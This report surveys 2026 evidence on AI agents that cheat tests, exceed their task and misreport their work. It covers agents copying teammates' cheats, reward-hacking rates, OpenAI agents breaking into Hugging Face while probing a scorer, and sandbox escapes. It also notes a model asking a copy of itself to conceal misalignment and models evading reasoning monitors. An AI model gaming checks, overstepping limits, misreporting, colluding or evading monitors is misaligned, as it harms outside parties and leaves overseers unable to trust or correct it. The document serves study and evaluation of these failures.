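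When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. Much of this was due to the reward, because the agents were told to meet a standard that a cheat could meet. But the bad standard doesn't explain the later cheating. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated.

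The habit also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did the same, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The experiments varied only what the agents saw, so they support a causal conclusion about exposure. They also complicate the assumption that other parties' interests don't interfere. The teammates had no conflict of interest and may all have worked for the same principal, yet one agent's bad solution made the others less useful to that principal. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain, since Vaid chose tasks where cheating was possible.

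Models differ enormously in how often they take such opportunities. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested leading models on 25 scenarios in which a model could raise its score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
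| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If every model faced the same flawed scoring, the flaw alone can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference in their rates. Most of the difference must come from how developers train or instruct their models, which is encouraging because it means a low rate is achievable even with flawed scoring. However, 25 scenarios cover few kinds of work. One run of each would give a rate in steps of 4%, so a figure of 0.8% requires repeated runs, which make the rate more precise but don't add new situations.

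According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control. It developed 12 of its 17 tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own models were among the worst for reward hacking, so there is little sign of favouritism.

### Agents that exceed the task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

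According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

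The agents' clearest failure was overstepping their limits, because nothing in the task entitled them to attack an outside company. The effort they put into the scorer also suggests that their goal differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to learn how capable they were, while they worked on the score meant to measure this. They hardly lacked ability. The test environment should also have kept mistakes harmless and allowed another try, as a simulator does, but the damage reached a company that had no part in the test, and restarting the test couldn't undo it.

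How the agents came to have these motives is a separate question. About a week after OpenAI's first account, and before the investigators published their report, METR called on developers to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment conditions produced the motives behind them. The incident may also be weak evidence of what customers would have experienced. OpenAI believes, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This assessment concerns the safeguards around the model more than the model's aims.

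Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about the company's models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic has also measured how often its models leave a restricted environment, known as a sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. Most of the tasks had no solution inside it. The test recorded how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside:

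| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Across 1,800 scenarios, the number of cases fell from about 700 with Mythos 5 to about 56 with Mythos 5.2. When a task has no permitted solution, an agent serves its principal best by stopping and reporting the obstacle. An agent that aims only to finish will do worse, however capable it is, so this test separates respect for limits from ability better than most.

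OpenAI's record is more uneven. Its card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many higher-severity flags for misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the tasks simulated OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, so they are closer to ordinary work than a scenario designed to elicit misbehavior, although OpenAI's staff may use the agent differently from its customers.

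In late September, OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing whether it kept to its authorised scope. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

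Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's model card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, so it did worse than the older public model on one of the two problems that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. Its very low rate in Gray Swan's test doesn't contradict this, because an agent can refuse to cheat and still write a report that makes its work look more complete than it is. A principal who relies on that report may accept unfinished work, much as evaluators who couldn't see an error message overrated the software assistant that hid it.

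### Work that still needs a person

Some failures would remain even if the agent had exactly the right goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents get with open-ended research on their own. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the results, because they knew the questions better than an overworked anonymous reviewer would.

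The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. The agents again seem to have failed for lack of ability. They could build and run experiments but struggled with other critical parts of research.

Two papers are a small sample. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The graders had also spent months on one approach to the question and might have undervalued another, but they knew the subject well, so a superficial answer was less likely to fool them.

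Newer models show a similar weakness in judgment. Anthropic had teams work on difficult scientific problems with help from Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But the card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited only loosely relevant work and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. A team that couldn't spot these errors might have followed the model in the wrong direction.

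However, ability is improving quickly. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. For one, it completed largely on its own a calculation that physicists had found too laborious to finish in 2003. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

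These successes are consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' findings, because finding a vulnerability or finishing a calculation starts from a precise question, whereas the agents in their study also had to work out which experiments would answer a broad one. But the models they tested are no longer the newest, and a repeat of the study could turn out differently. OpenAI has since judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

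### How often do agents fail in ordinary use?

None of these cases gives a failure rate for everyday work. Investigators study incidents because something went badly wrong, and testers design scenarios to make failure likely. Suppose one ordinary task in a thousand resembled Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. Mythos 5's rate of 39% would then mean about four violations in 10,000 tasks, and Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% about three in 100,000. The test compares models well, but it doesn't measure how often such situations arise, and both estimates are proportional to that frequency.

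User reports come from real work, but nobody knows how many tasks the users gave their agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. That would be 0.36% of a million tasks, but only 0.00036% of a billion. The site's compilers haven't verified the reports, and they used a language model to classify them.

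The collection does give some idea of what users complain about. A report can belong to several categories:

| Complaint | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |

The classifier rated about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. People complain much more often about agents overstepping the task than about agents cheating, but this may partly be because overstepping is easier to notice. A user soon finds out that an agent has deleted her files, but she may never discover that it wrote a program only to pass the tests.

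Controlled tests are also less reliable when the agent suspects it is in one. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's figures. Reviewers used tools that read a model's internal signals, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 35% of Mythos 5.1's.

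The post's main criticism is that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the effect could be large. If a model recognised half of all scenarios as tests and never broke a rule in those, a measured violation rate of 3% would mean a rate of 6% in the rest. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model took more liberties when it believed that nobody could get hurt.

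METR had anticipated this difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra adds to this concern by reporting that, in some tests, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

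The drop from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test is probably a real change in what the models did there, because the test counts actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning. It is less certain that the models would behave as well if they were sure nobody was testing them. METR argues that evaluators can't establish this with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.
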